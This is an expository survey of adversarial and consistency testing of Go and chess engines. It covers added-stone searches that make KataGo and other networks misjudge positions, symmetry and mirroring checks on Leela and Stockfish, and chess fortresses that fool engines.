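The policy attack on KataGo's network with η_adv = 0.7 averaged 231,895 positions for the target and 707 for the examiner. The formula gives a speed-up of 185,516,000 / 797,495, or about 232.6, which agrees with the reported 232.

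### Results for networks without look-ahead

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a program from earlier work by two of the team. KataGo was by far the strongest, winning more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits. The test set of 99 games included some played by versions of AlphaGo and finals of two professional tournaments.

The table gives the percentage of games in which the program found at least one failure by adding one stone, and by adding up to two. The targets used their networks without any search.

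| Engine | Misjudgement, η_adv = 0.5 | Misjudgement, η_adv = 0.7 | Losing move, η_adv = 0.5 | Losing move, η_adv = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

With η_adv = 0.9, which requires an almost complete reversal, adding two stones still made KataGo's network misjudge the position in 62% of games and choose a losing move in 48%.

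These percentages count games in which at least one altered position made the target fail, so they don't measure how often an added stone causes a failure. In the policy attack on KataGo with η_adv = 0.7, the target evaluated an average of 231,895 positions per game, and the program found a failure in 82% of games. If that average includes the games without a failure, this is about one failure for every 280,000 altered positions. The failures found come disproportionately from late in the game because the search runs backwards and stops at the first success.

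KataGo was the hardest engine to trick into a losing move, as its strength would suggest. Playing strength did not predict misjudged positions in the same way. Leela Zero was the hardest to trick into misjudging a position, ahead of ELF OpenGo and KataGo. CGI was by far the easiest, and the search needed to try only about 40 altered positions per game to find a large error. Errors this common may mean that CGI's value output reacts to the unusual moves in general rather than to anything specific about the board.

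KataGo's network blundered in fewer games when the added stones were restricted to settled territory. Lan and colleagues dropped this restriction for four of the game collections, again with η_adv = 0.7. Adding two stones then made the network choose a losing move in every game, compared with 80% to 100% of games under the restriction. But the examiner had to check many more candidates, possibly because stones in open areas more often change the real value of the position.

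The search found failures in every type of game. Averaged over the four engines, adding two stones led to a losing move with η_adv = 0.7 in 82% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, 96% of finals of the LG Cup (a professional tournament), and 87% of an additional set of amateur games from the Fox server. The lowest rate was 80%, in AlphaGo Master's 60 games against human champions, all of which it won.

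Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are harder to attack, because the winner is obvious and it takes a larger mistake to lose. To test this, they generated games between KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits and its weaker 20-block network with varying numbers of visits, playing 20 games for each setting. When the weaker side had only 5 visits, adding one stone never caused a losing move in the 20 games. The attack succeeded more often as the weaker side received more visits. This supports their explanation and suggests that close games are the best place to look for blunders.

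### Results with look-ahead

Tests with search were much more limited because they take a lot of computation. Lan and colleagues ran them only for KataGo, on the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with η_adv = 0.5 and at most 50 visits. With one visit, KataGo uses its network alone. The table again shows the percentage of games with at least one failure.

| KataGo's visits | Misjudgement, one stone | Misjudgement, two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, two stones |
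|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 5 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

The paper's abstract reports that adding two stones can make KataGo, searching with 50 visits, play a losing move in 58% of games. But in the results, 58% (11 of 19 games) is the rate of misjudgements, and the rate of losing moves is 68% (13 of 19). With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% rate is about 46% to 85%.

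A very short search made losing moves more common. With one added stone, KataGo's network alone played a losing move in 84% of games, but with 5 visits it did so in every game, probably because one or two wrong evaluations can outweigh a good first choice in such a small search. Longer searches did better. With one added stone, the number of games with a losing move fell from 15 at 25 visits to 4 at 50 visits.

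It's unclear how far this decline would continue, because Lan and colleagues report no success rates for more than 50 visits, though one of their published examples fools KataGo with 100. They defend the 50-visit limit by pointing out that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, was already superhuman with 50 simulations. But players often give KataGo hundreds or thousands of visits, and CHAI's superhuman benchmark for it is 4,096.

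The method also becomes less efficient when the target uses search. In the policy attack with 50 visits, the program ran the target on 89,512 positions per game and the examiner on 41,702. If each run of the target takes 50 network evaluations, the speed-up over brute force is less than twofold. At 4,096 visits, running the target on the same number of positions would alone take about 367 million evaluations per game. The examiner would also need far more than 800 visits.

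### What amateurs could confirm

Lan and colleagues showed 100 of their examples, chosen at random, to three amateurs ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, ranging from ordinary club player to strong amateur. The players first saw the original board and the added stones. They quickly recognised that the stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and agreed about the other 10% after more thought and discussion.

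The players then compared the target's moves before and after the change. They confirmed that the new move was a losing one in every case when the target was a network without search, but in only 70% of cases when it used MCTS. Search tends to avoid the most obvious errors, so the remaining ones are more subtle. In the example with 100 visits, White's move lets a large set of stones die, but the players found this hard to verify even after seeing the better move.

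The abstract reports that 90% of the examples made the engine play an obviously inferior move. In the study itself, 90% is the share of examples in which the players quickly saw that the added stones were meaningless. The figures for obvious mistakes are 100% and 70%, and 70% is more relevant to engines as people normally use them.

The amateurs also had considerable help, because they saw the engine's move on the original board. The study therefore shows that they could recognise the better of two moves, but they might not have found it themselves. Lan and colleagues don't describe any control examples in which the new move was fine, so we can't tell how readily the players would have accepted a false claim of error.

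In an experiment on NoGo, a program replaced human verifiers. NoGo is a board game in which captures are illegal and a player without a legal move loses. The target was the network of an AlphaZero-style engine on a 9×9 board, and the examiner was the same engine with 800 simulations. The verifier was a traditional MCTS program with 1,000 simulations, which had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target.

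NoGo has no territory, so added stones could go anywhere that passed the other tests. In 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found a losing move by the target that the verifier could confirm. The weaker program did not share the target's network, so its agreement is more independent than the examiner's. But the target played without search, so the result doesn't show that the full NoGo engine makes these mistakes.

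### How much of the failure comes from the move history

The engine receives the added stones as the latest moves. In KataGo's original design, the network's input includes the locations of the last five moves and which of the last five turns were passes, so an altered position gives the network a history that strong players would almost never produce. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the results, because a failure might come from the odd history rather than the board position.

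Recent moves give a network useful information. Hoffmann asked about this on a chess programming forum in 2025, in *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, and another member answered with an explanation by David Wu, KataGo's author. In self-play, a search much stronger than the network alone chooses the moves, so the network can make better predictions by assuming that the earlier moves were good. The assumption fails in lines that contain blunders, but accuracy matters less there because the search only needs to show that the blunder was bad.

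Wu illustrates this with a corridor that has a lever at each end, one good and one bad. If a strong search has just stepped left, a network that can't identify the good lever should still continue left, because the search probably looked far enough ahead to identify it.

The same reasoning could explain KataGo's mistake at E1. If White's stones were about to die, a strong White player would have defended them. White has instead just played in settled territory, which is some evidence that the stones are safe. A network that relies on the move history would then give the killing move a lower prior, and a 50-visit search doesn't correct the error.

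KataGo's training includes some bad moves, but probably too few of this kind to prevent the problem. In its first main run, 2.5% of positions branched off into an alternative move. One in twenty of those moves was completely random, or 0.125% of positions, and only some of the random moves would have landed in settled territory.

Lan and colleagues found direct evidence that move history affects KataGo's choice of move. In the E1 example, KataGo's network finds the right move without any search once its input shows that White's last real move was at E3, even though the stones on the board are the same.

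They also tried a simple remedy, which runs the network on two versions of the game record. One is the actual record s. The other, s̄, contains the same moves but puts the last two earlier, so that different moves appear to be the most recent. The engine then averages the two sets of priors:

p_r(a|s) = ( p(a|s) + p(a|s̄) ) / 2

On the 19 self-play games with η_adv = 0.5, averaging reduced the success rate for losing moves from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. The one-stone result is better than KataGo's with 25 visits, and averaging takes only two network evaluations.

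The odd history therefore explains some of the failures, but this experiment can't show how many, because the actual record still supplies half of the averaged priors and the reordered record still has the added stones among its last few moves. The remaining failures could come from the history, the board or both. Testing the same board with other histories, or with none, would help to separate these causes.

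KataGo has settings that make such a test easier. In a 2024 copy of its configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the engine by default ignores earlier moves when it analyses a position but uses them when it plays a game. The file suggests turning the history off in play if KataGo must continue from a position reached by moves it did not choose. Someone who loads one of these examples into an analysis program may therefore see the right move, even though KataGo would blunder on the same board in a game. The version also matters, because the release notes *Various bugfixes for search and training* list a fix to how KataGo handles the earlier ladder status of stones when it hides the history.

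Removing the history can also cause a blunder. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a chess position in which an early version of Leela Chess Zero pushed a pawn and allowed a pin that won its queen. Cooke's program had given Leela only the current board. When he supplied the moves that led to the position, Leela castled instead. This is one user's report about one position, but it shows that a tester can't avoid the problem by leaving the history out.

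A failure that depends on the move history still counts, because the engine receives that history in a real game. With such a failure, the engine may evaluate the board well enough but rely too much on its opponent playing sensibly, and hiding or reordering a few moves might fix the problem. If the failure persists whatever the history, the network is probably evaluating the arrangement of stones incorrectly.

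### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this search on current KataGo networks. The success rates therefore apply only to engines from 2022 and earlier, and they don't show whether KataGo's newer transformer networks are equally sensitive to added stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, but it uses trained opponents rather than this search.

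Lan and colleagues dismiss the trained opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because its wins depend on an unusual scoring rule. The paper also includes a hand-built position in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. Yet when KataGo played itself from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. The mistake is easy for people to understand, but the paper says the board is quite unlike one from a real game. Adding stones to recorded games produces much more natural positions, although the failures are harder to confirm.

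Exact solvers could reduce the dependence on an examiner. Shih and Wu argue in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) that exact solutions provide a sound basis for evaluating AlphaZero-style programs. A relevance zone is the part of the board on which a proof depends, so a stone outside it can't affect whether the group lives or dies. A solver could therefore prove that an added stone changes nothing in a local fight, while the examiner can only estimate this. But a proof about one group doesn't establish who wins the whole game, so the solver couldn't show on its own that a move elsewhere on the board was a blunder.

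## Searching chess positions for contradictory evaluations

The Go search in the previous section needs an examiner that is right when the target engine is wrong. A chess tester can sometimes do without one by checking whether an engine's own evaluations contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues used such consistency checks to search for misjudgements by Leela and Stockfish.

### How a contradiction proves a mistake

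The argument uses two relations. P is a relation between positions, such as "one is the mirror image of the other", and Q is a relation between values, such as "the two are equal". A consistency rule states that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

where y₁ to yₙ are the true values of the positions x₁ to xₙ. Suppose the positions satisfy P but the engine's evaluations break Q. The true values satisfy Q, so the engine's evaluations can't all be true. One violation is enough to prove an error.

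Small gaps prove very little. The true value of a chess position is −1, 0 or 1, but an engine's evaluation is an expected result that can lie anywhere in between, so an evaluation of 0.3 is never exactly right. If two positions share the true value V and the engine rates them v₁ and v₂, then

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ |v₁ − V| + |v₂ − V|

and at least one evaluation is wrong by half the gap or more. A gap of 0.05 therefore proves an error of only 0.025, which almost any cautious evaluation has. If the gap is more than 1, at least one evaluation must be closer to a wrong result than to the right one.

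### The four checks

Fluri and colleagues apply four rules. Leela scores every position from the point of view of the player to move, so when a check involves playing a move, the evaluations before and after it should be equal and opposite.

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the result.
- Board symmetries: if a position has no pawns and no castling rights, its value stays the same under three rotations and four reflections of the board.
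- Colour mirroring: if White and Black exchange their set-ups and the move passes to the other colour, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- Recommended moves: if the engine plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should hardly change.

The first three rules are strict, provided that the tester carries over the castling rights and fifty-move count correctly. The fourth is approximate because the engine becomes more certain as the game goes on. If it rates a position at 0.3 and wins 70 half-moves later, its evaluation has to rise by 0.7, an average of 0.01 per half-move. Fluri and colleagues put this unavoidable drift at about 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and don't count such small gaps as failures.

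A large gap in evaluation after a recommended move is a contradiction even if the move is bad, because Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the best move it found. The check therefore compares two estimates of the value of the position after that move. The second estimate comes from a search that starts one half-move later and uses all its visits on that position. If it is much worse for the player who moved, the move may be a blunder. The other three checks don't single out a move in this way.

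### How often Leela contradicts itself

The tests used Leela 0.29 with 400 visits per evaluation, on settings that made the results almost exactly repeatable. For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games in the Caissabase database. They counted a position as middlegame if it came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board, including at least six queens, rooks, bishops or knights, or at least seven if there was no queen.

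For the symmetry check, they used their 200,000 random boards, each with eight pieces and no pawns. They compared each board with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table shows how often that difference exceeded each threshold.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
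| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

About 180 of the synthetic boards and 120 of the master positions with a recommended move had a gap above 0.5. Gaps above 1 occurred in three of the checks, but in fewer than one position in 10,000.

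The rates for different checks are not directly comparable. The symmetry check gives seven chances to find a contradiction on every board, and the boards are unlike those in Leela's training games. Colour mirroring is an unusually easy test for Leela. Its network, like AlphaZero's, receives every board from the point of view of the player to move, so a mirrored position probably gives the network nearly the same input as the original.

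Finding large contradictions by random sampling takes a lot of computation. Each synthetic board needs eight evaluations of 400 visits, or 3,200 in total. Only 0.09% of boards show a gap above 0.5, so finding one takes about 3.6 million visits. Testing recommended moves needs only two evaluations per position, but the failure rate is lower, so finding a failure still takes about 2.7 million visits.

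For comparison, language models usually fail a similar test. *Beyond Accuracy* gave six of them 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models also labelled many of the rotated boards illegal, often giving two kings on one side as the reason, although every board had one king of each colour.

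### A genetic search for larger gaps

Leela evaluates most randomly sampled boards consistently, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the boards with the largest gaps between evaluations, then combines and alters them. The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to the network's internals. To keep the search simple, they looked for contradictions only under the half turn.

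1. The algorithm generates 1,000 random pawnless boards.
2. It scores each board by its fitness, the difference between Leela's evaluations of the board and of the same board after a half turn.
3. It selects parents by tournament, which means comparing boards within a random group, here a tenth of the population, and keeping the fittest.
4. It pairs the selected boards at random and exchanges some of their pieces, a step called crossover. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights and bishops can change places. Both players on each board still have the same set of pieces.
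5. It mutates each board with a randomly chosen rule. It may move a piece to an adjacent or random empty square, play a legal move that captures nothing, change whose turn it is, replace one type of piece with another for both players, or rotate or reflect the whole board.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for 20 generations, or fewer if it meets an early-stopping rule, and then starts again with new random boards. The whole search ends after 50,000 positions.

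Random sampling also had 50,000 positions, and Leela used 1,600 visits in both cases. The researchers ran the genetic search three times.

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | < 0.01% |
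| Genetic, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic search found four to ten times as many gaps above 0.5 as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues say it finds up to nine times as many failures, which matches the first run's ratio for gaps above 0.75. The second run's ratio was about twice as high, but random sampling found only around five boards with gaps that large, so neither ratio is precise.

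The genetic search found fewer gaps above 0.05, which is odd because every large gap also counts towards that total. This may be because the two searches used different symmetries. If random sampling kept the seven transformations of the main experiment, each of its boards had seven chances to produce a small gap, compared with one in the genetic search. The comparison would then also understate how much the genetic search helps with large gaps.

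The number of failures probably overstates how many different weaknesses the search found. A full run of 20 generations uses 20,000 positions, so 50,000 positions allow only two and a half runs, unless some stop early. Boards from the same run can share ancestors and may fail for the same reason. The results also don't show how the engine performs on realistic positions, because nothing in the algorithm favors boards that could arise in a game. A genetic search over master positions would need mutations that keep the position plausible.

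### What more visits change

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of visits. With one visit, Leela relies almost entirely on its network.

| Gap | 1 visit | 100 visits | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits | 3,200 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| > 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| > 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
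| > 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| > 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| > 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| > 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The first 100 visits remove nearly all the large contradictions. Progress is slower after that, and an eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits reduces the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

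On a log-log plot, the number of failures falls almost in a straight line as visits increase. If this trend continued, cutting the number of gaps above 0.25 tenfold would take roughly 13 times as many visits, and cutting the number above 0.05 tenfold would take about 80 times as many. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded percentages and on data only up to 3,200 visits.

The largest gaps, those above 0.75, disappeared sooner. No master position had one at 1,600 visits or more, although this doesn't rule out rarer cases. The genetic search found gaps this large at 1,600 visits, but it used synthetic boards and a different check, so it doesn't show how many remain in game positions.

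### A contradiction that leads to mate

Some of the contradictions involve losing moves. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. When it evaluated the position after the rook move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move allows White to mate.

These percentages are not the same as the evaluations in the tables. If q is Leela's expected result and d its estimated chance of a draw, then

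chance of winning = (q + 1 − d) / 2

A 0% chance of winning could describe a drawn position as well as a lost one, so the drop in the percentage doesn't prove on its own that the rook move loses. The example is convincing because of the mate, which a player who knows the line can check against every defence without judging who was better beforehand. To prove that the move was a blunder, the player would also have to find a move that avoids defeat, since the position may already have been lost.

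Most violations are weaker evidence of a blunder, because they show only that the engine misjudged a position. Fluri and colleagues argue in a post about the paper that the estimated chance of winning matters because the engine bases its decisions on it, but those decisions depend on how the available moves compare. If an engine rates every move 0.4 too low on one of two mirrored boards, it will contradict itself and still choose the same move on both.

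The engine may choose different moves on the two boards and be right on both. In a position with two winning moves, it could play one on the original board and the mirror image of the other on the mirrored board. A tester looking for blunders should translate both moves back to the original board and, where they differ, ask an examiner to compare them. On the synthetic boards, the tester can look up the exact result after any capture, because these boards contain only one more piece than the seven-piece tablebases cover.

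### Stockfish and the problem of comparing engines

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with its neural network and one with the older, hand-written evaluation formula. To match Leela's strength at 400 visits, they adjusted the length of Stockfish's searches until each version scored about equally with Leela over at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed to search about 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the formula.

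The table shows the share of positions with a gap above 0.5. In the last column, Stockfish used the formula but searched only 81,000 positions, which makes it much weaker than the network version.

| Check | Network, 81,000 | Formula, 4.1 million | Formula, 81,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
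| Board symmetries | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

At equal strength, the version with the formula was more consistent than the one with the network, but this advantage disappeared when both searched the same number of positions. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that a longer search improves consistency more than a better evaluation does.

These figures are far higher than Leela's, but the two engines use different scales, so the difference doesn't show that Stockfish is less reliable. Stockfish reports its score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Fluri and colleagues used Stockfish's own formula to convert this into chances of a win, draw and loss, and then into a value between −1 and 1. The formula gives a 100% chance of winning, and so a value of 1, once the score is high enough, whereas Leela gives a value of exactly 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. If both engines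 rated one board as probably winning and its mirror image as level, the gap between the two values might be 1 for Stockfish and 0.8 for Leela.

Comparing how the checks rank within each engine is safer. Colour mirroring produced by far the fewest failures in Leela, but in Stockfish it produced about as many as the recommended-move check. The difference in scale can't easily explain this, so the two engines probably fail for partly different reasons.

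The searches in this experiment were also very short. The version of Stockfish that played AlphaZero in 2017 would have searched 81,000 positions in about a thousandth of a second. Failures at this setting may therefore matter little to someone who runs Stockfish for a minute.

### Metamorphic testing of Stockfish

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks a program by running it on related inputs and comparing the outputs, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) used it to test Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They found deviations for every rule they tried, and showed that their tool could also test the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

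The rules tested include reflections of the board, colour mirroring and recommended moves. Another rule is that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen should never make the evaluation worse for its owner. This is usually true, but a queen attacks more squares than a rook, so the replacement can leave the opponent with no legal move and turn a win into a stalemate. A violation would therefore not prove an error unless the tester ruled out such cases. The queen rule produced very few violations.

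Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study and then changed its conditions. They describe how Méndez and colleagues decide whether two scores x and y, in centipawns, are close enough. The scores pass if either of these conditions holds:

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ or |x − y| ≤ ε

The relative condition keeps unimportant differences between large scores from counting as violations. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns both mean an easy win, and their relative difference is only 0.048. Scores of 50 and 150 are also 100 centipawns apart, but the difference matters much more to a player, and the relative difference is 0.5.

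Martin and colleagues obtained nearly the same results as the first study when they used the original positions and settings. For colour mirroring, 30.9% of positions failed under the strictest thresholds (δ = 0.05, ε = 10) and 10.5% under the loosest (δ = 0.5, ε = 100).

However, Stockfish had searched to a depth of only ten plies, or five moves by each side. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, who all said this was too shallow for any purpose. The players typically used depths of 25 or 30 themselves. The original test set also contained randomly generated positions, checkmate problems and endings, many of which would rarely occur in a game.

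Searching deeper did not solve the problem on its own. When Stockfish searched the original positions to depths of 15 and 20, the share of failures under colour-mirroring rose by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds. The share of failures under reflection fell by only about two points.

The choice of positions mattered more. Martin and colleagues first kept only the original positions that came from real games, about 600, and left the depth at ten. Under the loosest thresholds, the failure rate for colour mirroring fell from about 10% to about 1%. They then tested 21,000 positions at a depth of 20, taken from Lichess games by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. Averaged over the thresholds, 3.4% failed the reflection check, and almost none did when ε was above 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results to version 15.

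Individual positions can still produce large contradictions at considerable depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. After colour mirroring, it gave the same side, now Black, an advantage of 2.17 pawns. Only the second score suggests a decisive advantage. The two scores were close enough to pass at every depth from 12 to 19 and from 25 to 30, so a test at just one of those depths would have missed the contradiction.

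Martin and colleagues also sampled 200 realistic positions and gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes for each, with no depth limit. For every position, they found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped.

### Why mirrored boards get different scores

Martin and colleagues traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. Stockfish lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order, and reflecting the board changes that order. Searching a good move early lets Stockfish rule out many alternatives quickly, so a different order leads it to explore different lines.

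In a textbook alpha-beta search, move order affects the search time but not the result. Stockfish takes shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, so the order can also change which lines it examines properly. The effect fades as the search deepens and corrects its early mistakes.

To test this explanation, the researchers modified Stockfish to list the moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated the difference in 95.4% of the random positions whose scores had disagreed under colour mirroring, and in 64.5% of the Lichess positions. At depth 20, it did so in only 10.0% and 4.9%, though it reduced the difference to less than 0.4 in about half the positions. Move order therefore explains most of the disagreements at depth 10 but only part of those at depth 20.

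The largest remaining gaps were mostly harmless. In about 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones, Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but not on the other. The scores then differ enormously, but one side may be winning easily on both boards, and a player who misses the quickest mate can still win. This is another reason contradictory evaluations seldom come with a losing move. Using the same move order resolved about half of these cases, and a manual review of some of the others suggested that they were also one-sided.

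Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions result from how Stockfish searches and are not a bug. Stockfish's developers could force a symmetric move order, but this would slow the program without making it play better. That is a good reason not to change the code, but at least one of the two scores is still wrong, and someone who stops the search at depth 20 can still get a misleading evaluation.

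The replication is also discouraging for finding blunders in realistic positions, because it suggests that most of Stockfish's contradictions disappear with deeper search and are rare in the positions that matter to players. Consistent evaluations from a deep search can still be wrong. If Stockfish wrongly evaluates a drawn position as winning because of a material advantage, it will probably make the same mistake on the mirror image, and none of the symmetry checks will detect it.

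## Chess fortresses and other composed positions

Fortresses are the best-known positions in which extra material misleads chess engines. In a fortress, the side with more material cannot break through, so the game is a draw. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) reports that the leading programs of the time typically showed a winning advantage in such positions.

### A fortress against an extra bishop

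This small fortress comes from Zahavy and colleagues' published test positions. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and White's pawns move up the board.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  k  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  B  p  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  p  P  .
5  .  K  .  .  p  P  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  P  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
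```

White has an extra bishop, but the six pawns block each other. A bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. White's bishop moves on light squares and all three black pawns stand on dark ones, so it can never attack them. That leaves the white king, which has to come round the left side because Black's pawns guard g5 and h6. The pawns on e5 and f6 each have another pawn defending them, so the only real target is g7, and Black defends it by keeping the king nearby. A typical attempt goes like this:

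1. White plays Kc5 and Black plays Ke7.
2. White plays Kd5 and Black returns with Kf8.
3. White plays Kd6. Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

White can avoid the stalemate by moving the bishop, but this gives the black king another square. If the bishop stops guarding e8, the king can step there and come back, because f8 is a dark square and the bishop can never control it. If the bishop stops guarding g8, the king can use g8 and h8, from which it still defends g7.

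More bishops of the same colour don't help. Zahavy and colleagues include versions with four and nine light-squared bishops, and both are still draws. The version with nine could not arise in a game, because White still has three pawns and so can have promoted at most five, giving at most six light-squared bishops.

### The Penrose position

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a more extreme example in 2017 to test how human thinking differs from a computer's. White is to move.

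```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop and one for a pawn), Black is 29 points ahead. But Black's own pieces and pawns hem in the queen and both rooks, and every black pawn is blocked. The black king's only free square would be b7, but White's pawn on c6 guards it.

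Black can therefore move only the three bishops, which are all on dark squares. White's four pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can't attack them. The white king can move diagonally between light squares for the rest of the game, and the bishops can't check it there.

White has seven legal moves. Four of them move the king to a light square and keep the draw. The other three lose:

- If White's b-pawn takes the rook on a4, Black's queen recaptures and gets out.
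- If White's c-pawn takes the rook on b5, Black recaptures with the king or queen, and the other pieces follow.
- If the pawn on c6 advances to c7, a bishop takes it, and the black king can leave through b7.

### Why engines rate a fortress as a win

Material is a good guide to the result in ordinary games, so an evaluation learned from or tuned on those games will give it a lot of weight. Zahavy and colleagues tried variants of the Penrose position on a web version of Stockfish. It correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had only one bishop but got it wrong when Black had two. They suggest that engines misjudge these positions beyond a certain amount of extra material, though the web version wasn't running at full strength.

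Looking ahead doesn't correct the mistake, because Black still has the queen, rooks and bishops after ten or twenty moves. An alpha-beta search evaluates the positions at the end of its lines and finds the same large advantage for Black in all of them. It can detect a draw by repetition, but Black can avoid one by choosing another bishop move. The three bishops have 26 dark squares available, which allows 2,600 arrangements even before counting the white king's moves.

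The fifty-move rule eventually ends the game in a draw, but when the count starts, that draw is 100 half-moves away. Guid and Bratko note that programming this rule into an engine doesn't always help it avoid a draw when its search depth is limited.

MCTS has a similar difficulty. In the Penrose position, White has four safe king moves and Black usually has about 19 bishop moves in reply, so each pair of moves multiplies the number of lines by about 76. After three pairs there are roughly 439,000 lines. With a million visits, the search can follow some lines much further, but it is unlikely to reach the fifty-move draw often enough to change the average. Most visits end with the network's estimate of a position that is still a fortress.

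Guid and Bratko thought MCTS might detect fortresses. In 2012, many MCTS programs evaluated a position by playing games out to the end, so a lack of progress would show up in the results. AlphaZero's version stops at a network evaluation, so it depends on the network recognising the fortress.

The network's errors also don't simply follow the material count. Zahavy and colleagues examined a reduced-scale AlphaZero on the Penrose position and found that the network alone predicted a win for White, who is 29 points behind in material, while AlphaZero predicted a loss for White after search. The network's priors were about equal for all legal moves, including the three that lose. In a second position by Penrose, the network again predicted a win for White, but search corrected this to a draw.

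### Watching whether the evaluation rises

Guid and Bratko proposed a way to detect fortresses with an ordinary engine. If a position is really winning, the evaluation should rise as the engine searches deeper and finds more progress, such as another captured pawn or a promotion, whereas in a fortress it levels off. Several moves in a fortress also tend to get nearly the same score, since none of them achieves anything.

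They tested this on 12 fortresses from *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual*, a standard textbook, using the engines Rybka and Houdini at depths of 2 to 20 half-moves. In all 12, the evaluation stayed practically constant from some depth onwards, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's. In another fortress from the book, Rybka gave its five best moves almost identical scores from depth 9 onwards.

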